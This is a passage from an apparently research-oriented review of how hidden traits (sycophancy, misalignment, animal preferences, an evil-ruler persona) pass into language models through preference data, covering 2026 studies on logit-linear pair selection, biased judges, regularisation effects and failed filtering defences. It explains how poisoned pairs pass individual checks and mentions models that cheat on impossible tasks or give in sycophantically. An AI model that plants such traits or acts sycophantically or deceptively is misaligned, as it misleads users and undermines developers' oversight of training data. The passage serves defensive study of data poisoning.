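*Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers kept the top tenth of a public dataset and removed pairs directly related to the instruction. When asked about budgeting, one trained model warned of "the elephant in the bushes". Other instructions made student models answer in a language absent from the data or adopt the persona of an evil ruler. The effect also carried over to different model families. Hu and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter model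 to select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs. DPO on these pairs made five student models more sycophantic or more misaligned than DPO on random pairs did.

The selected pairs look ordinary because each one contributes very little to the trait. Suppose each pair pushes the student towards the trait by 0.02 on average, with random variation of about 1 in either direction. A single pair would point towards the trait only 51% of the time, so reading it would reveal almost nothing. Over 25,000 pairs, the pushes add up to about 500, while the random variation adds up to about 158. Every pair can therefore pass an individual check even though the full dataset trains the student towards the trait.

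### A judge that passes on a trait through its labels

A judge model's choices can have a similar effect, even though it writes none of the training text. In Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues' *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), an unbiased Qwen model wrote five number lists for each prompt. A second copy, told to love a particular animal, served as the judge. For each prompt, the chosen response was the list whose likelihood this instruction increased most, relative to a neutral prompt, and the rejected response was the list it favoured least.

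After DPO on these pairs, the student's preference for cats was 5.5 points higher than a control model's. With the labels reversed, it was 7.9 points lower. The preference for lions rose by 9.5 points, and the effect was weakest for pandas. A second round of judging and training strengthened the effect in some cases, so a biased judge could do more harm in repeated self-training.

Magistrali and colleagues measured the effect of the hidden instruction directly, much as logit-linear selection does. They only briefly explored ordinary judges, which read two answers and state a verdict in text. Their experiment shows that labels can carry a trait, but it did not measure how much of a trait an ordinary judge would pass on.

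### Sycophancy in a real training pipeline

All of these experiments are artificial. The researchers picked a simple trait, gave the teacher or judge a strong push towards it and usually took all the data from that source. A real reviser would have weaker and more mixed tendencies.

The evidence closest to ordinary practice comes from *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), which measured how often OLMo 3, an open model with public training data, abandoned a correct answer after a challenge such as "Are you sure?" Almost half of OLMo 3's preference pairs follow the recipe of Geng and colleagues, in which Qwen3-32B writes every preferred answer and Qwen3-0.6B writes every rejected one. The larger Qwen model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the smaller one.

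| Preference training for OLMo-3-7B | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| All pairs | 32% |
| Only pairs from the two Qwen models | 35% |
| The same pairs with labels reversed | 0.6% |

The content of the pairs doesn't explain this. None showed a model giving in to a user who challenged a correct answer. When only one of the two answers accepted a user's false premise, that answer was the rejected one 89% of the time, so the pairs appeared to discourage sycophancy.

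How often the two generators themselves gave in predicted the student's rate much better. Let $s^+$ and $s^-$ be the rates at which the models that wrote the preferred and rejected answers give in. Across different pairs of generators, $\ln(s^+/s^-)$ explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate. Six other preference losses, including APO-zero, caused at least as much sycophancy as DPO, while SFT on the preferred answers increased it less than half as much as DPO did.

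The trait passed from Qwen models to an OLMo model, so the transfer here didn't need the shared starting point in Cloud and colleagues' work. The mechanism may differ, since nobody had removed subtle cues such as tone from the answers. This matters little to a developer, because reading the pairs wouldn't have revealed the problem either way. The study covers only students with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one kind of sycophancy.

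If the same pattern holds for revised pairs, it matters which model writes each half. When one model writes both, the log ratio is zero, so the model's traits should mostly cancel. A strong model correcting a weaker model's drafts is more like the Qwen pairing. The corrected versions of the date program could all be honest even if the model that wrote them cheats elsewhere.

### How much of the data one generator supplies

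Blank, Ying and colleagues extended the formula to mixed data by averaging the generators' rates, weighted by how many answers each one wrote. Suppose one generator gives in 8% of the time and every other model does so 4% of the time. If that generator writes all the preferred answers, the log-ratio is $\ln(8/4) = 0.69$. If it writes a tenth of them, the average rate is 4.4% and the log-ratio is 0.10. A slight fault in one generator therefore has a much larger effect when that generator supplies most of the data.

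In Feng and colleagues' experiments, more unique number lists strengthened the transfer, and repeating a small set many times was a poor substitute. A developer who has one reviser write ten times as many pairs may also strengthen the transfer of that reviser's habits to the student.

### Putting hidden effects into words

Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, tries to describe a hidden trait before anyone trains a student on the data. It searches for the system prompt that would make the original model most likely to produce the data:

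1. Software replaces the system prompt with a set of adjustable vectors and tunes them to fit the data, leaving the model itself unchanged.
2. The model reads the vectors as if they were its system prompt and tries to repeat them in words.
3. Software builds up the wording sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that fit the data best.

SALVE recovered 20 prompts from number lists generated by teacher models that favoured a particular animal, and 18 of them named the right animal. Asking GPT-5.4-mini to improve prompts over many rounds never produced one that did. SALVE often found the trait even when student models failed to learn it, so a student that seems unaffected doesn't show that its training data is clean.

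The researchers also tested the prompt-recovery method on the pairs they had selected for sycophancy and misalignment. For almost all of the five student models, at least one of three attempts produced a prompt that revealed the trait. One of these prompts began "Imagine you're a malevolent AI." Prompts recovered from random pairs were almost always generic.

These datasets all had a strong, deliberately added trait. The recovered prompts can also include invented details, such as a remark about carbohydrates in a prompt about sycophancy, and may capture only a dataset's most obvious effect. The OLMo 3 pairs, whose sycophancy was accidental, would be a useful next test.

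### Regularisation strengthens the transfer

Regularisation limits how freely training can change a model. Feng and colleagues found that it strengthens hidden transfer, although it might seem a natural defence. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student named cats 3% of the time if training could change all its weights freely. The rate was 87% when training changed only a rank-1 adapter, the most restricted kind of low-rank adapter. Penalising large weight changes also helped less restricted adapters pick up the preference.

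With 500,000 lists, the trait passed on strongly even in training without low-rank adapters. This contradicts the claim in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the effect depends on such adapters. That study used the same learning rate for adapters of every size, and Feng and colleagues got a different pattern when they tuned the rate for each size.

DPO behaved similarly on pairs from logit-linear selection. Raising $\beta$, which keeps the student closer to its starting point, strengthened the transfer, while at a low $\beta$ the student barely acquired the trait. Developers who use a high $\beta$ to limit unwanted changes, as Castricato and colleagues do, may therefore strengthen the transfer.

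Feng and colleagues suggest that regularisation favours simple changes, and that a general liking for cats is simpler than memorising thousands of lists. Complicated traits may behave differently. Either way, the same pairs can be harmless under one training setup and harmful under another, so a small trial run should use the settings planned for the full run.

### Which defences held

Using a generator from a different family mostly prevented transfer through number lists, where Feng and colleagues found only a weak effect between different starting models. It didn't stop sycophancy from transferring from Qwen to OLMo. The online post *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* reports another case, in which an OLMo base model called itself Claude 52.8% of the time after training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers, compared with 2.8% after training on human answers. Answers from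 Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little effect, so the result depends heavily on the generator.

Cleaning the text is also unreliable. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that neither filtering nor paraphrasing by another model consistently removed a planted preference. The preference passed between model families and grew stronger as the affected share of the data increased. Feng and colleagues report that later investigators traced this transfer to faint hints in the wording, which people and judge models could often spot, so some of it may be less hidden than it first appeared. Paraphrasing each half of a contrastive pair separately would also destroy the close match between them.

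Filtering failed in the OLMo 3 data too. Blank, Ying and colleagues removed the 60,000 pairs whose internal activity best matched the change towards sycophancy, and the student was still just as sycophantic. The same technique had removed 63% of a different fault in earlier work, so it can succeed when a limited number of pairs cause the problem. Here, about 75,000 random pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so discarding most of the dataset would have changed little. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* considers the more ordinary possibility that such filters fail because they miss very mild examples of the trait.

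Mixing generators is the best-supported remedy. The other main part of OLMo 3's data drew on 23 models, with GPT-4.1 choosing between answers, and training on it alone caused less than half of the full increase in sycophancy. Tülu 3 also used a mixed pool, and its sycophancy fell slightly during DPO. When the researchers replaced the pool's answers with ones from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled. Mixing can't remove a fault that most of the generators share, though. More capable models were also often more sycophantic, and a judge tends to prefer their answers.

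A developer can measure that directly by testing the generators before they write any pairs. For the coding agent, the developer would give each candidate reviser a set of impossible tasks and record how often it cheats. A reviser that cheats more often than the model whose drafts it corrects would be a poor choice, even if its corrections look honest.
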